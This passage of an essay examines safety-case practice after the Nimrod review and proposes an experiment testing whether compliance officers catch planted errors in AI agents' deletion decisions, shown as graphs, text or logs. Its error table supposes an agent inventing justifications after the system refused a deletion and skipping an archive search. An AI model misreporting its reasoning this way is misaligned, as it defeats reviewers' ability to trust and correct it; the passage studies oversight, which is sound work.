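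*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes how this happened. The manufacturer wrote the document without input from the crews and engineers who worked with the aircraft. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation, although 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been properly closed off or reduced. Audits of military safety cases tended to examine the process rather than the substance. A company would repeat this mistake if its auditors confirmed that every deletion had a graph with correct labels but never opened the archive.

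Haddon-Cave also repeats a warning from Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, that complex, coloured charts dazzle people and make both their makers and their readers overconfident. This is the judgment of experienced practitioners, not an experimental result. It fits the results on visual puzzles in *Graphionale*, where people liked the graphs and did worse with them, but not the results on verbal puzzles.

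Defenders of safety cases reply that the fault lies in how people write and review them. Haddon-Cave calls them "invaluable" when properly used. He recommended keeping them but renaming them "risk cases", shortening them, and giving operators and maintenance staff a major role in writing them. Hawkins (2025) gives the fullest reply in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*. He accepts three criticisms from Haddon-Cave and the safety engineer Nancy Leveson: authors look for evidence that the system is safe and ignore the rest, write the case after the design is finished, and treat it as a document to file. He proposes improving the process while keeping the existing notation.

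In Hawkins's method, developers look for challenges to each layer of the argument, decide how to answer them, and carry out those answers before continuing. Independent reviewers examine the result, and the developers revise it when the system or its use changes. He also separates the argument about risks from the argument about how far to trust the evidence, and links the two with a mark on the diagram. On the deletion graph, such a mark on C would lead to a separate argument for believing the export log, and an officer would see at once how little support that argument offered.

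Hawkins illustrates the method with an insulin pump, which shows how it works but not that it helps reviewers find more errors. The comparison with AI agents is also limited in practice, because an aircraft justifies months of independent review and a deletion request may justify only a few minutes. A company could put its rules and standard arguments through a thorough independent review once, then have people examine a sample of individual decisions.

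### An experiment with compliance staff

A limited search found no experiment in which compliance officers or auditors looked for errors in an argument graph. It did not cover accounting journals, which may contain related work. The nearest match, *Explainable Information Retrieval in the Audit Domain* (2025), suggests that auditors might prefer a short written summary for an expense claim and a diagram of contracts, entries and dates for a complicated question about revenue. It does not test whether either format helps them catch errors.

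The missing experiment would not be hard to design. Compliance officers would review an agent's past decisions, some with planted errors, and each officer would see one of three records: the argument graph, the same arguments in well-organised text, or the raw log of the agent's searches and actions. Without the text group, nobody could tell whether a difference between the graph and log groups came from the drawing or from the arguments in it. All the officers would also need the policies and a test copy of the company's databases to be able to discover a fact like D.

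The errors should cover every place where a decision can go wrong:

| Planted error | Example | Record that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision doesn't follow from the arguments | D is present and unanswered, but the agent deleted the file | Graph or text, with the action taken |
| Misread clause | "May keep" has become "must keep" | None alone; the officer has to read the policy |
| Wrong fact | The "recent" invoices are twelve years old | None alone; the officer has to check the database |
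| Missing attack | Two conflicting arguments use different names for the same file | Graph or text |
| Missing argument, evidence found | The archive search returned two of three invoices | Log |
| Missing argument, no search | The agent never opened the archive | Log, but only as a gap |
| Reasons added afterwards | The agent wrote C after the system refused a first deletion | Log |

Each officer might review 28 decisions, seven with one planted error each and 21 without. An officer who flagged every decision would catch all seven errors but also raise 21 false alarms, so the analysis should report both catches and false alarms. Officers should have to name the fault, so that a vague suspicion doesn't count as a catch. Questions about satisfaction and trust should come at the end and be scored separately.

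The main obstacle is finding enough participants. Suppose 40% of officers catch a given error with one type of record and 60% with another, about the same difference as on the hard verbal puzzles. If each officer reviews one such error, the experiment needs about 95 officers per type of record, or 285 for all three, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Few companies employ that many, so several would have to cooperate. A single company could start with missing arguments and give each officer several examples, although repeated judgments by one person provide less information than judgments by different people.

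The software should also record whether each officer opens the archive. Graph readers may do best when the decision doesn't follow from the arguments, because they can see the unanswered attack in the graph. They could do worse than log readers at noticing a missing argument, if a defence that looks complete persuades them to stop looking.

Even if only a quarter of the decisions contain errors, that is a higher rate than officers would see at work, and people who know they are in an experiment look harder. A company could follow up by planting a few flawed decisions among its officers' ordinary reviews, after telling them that it sometimes does this. It would then learn how many errors they catch during normal work, when nearly every graph is right.
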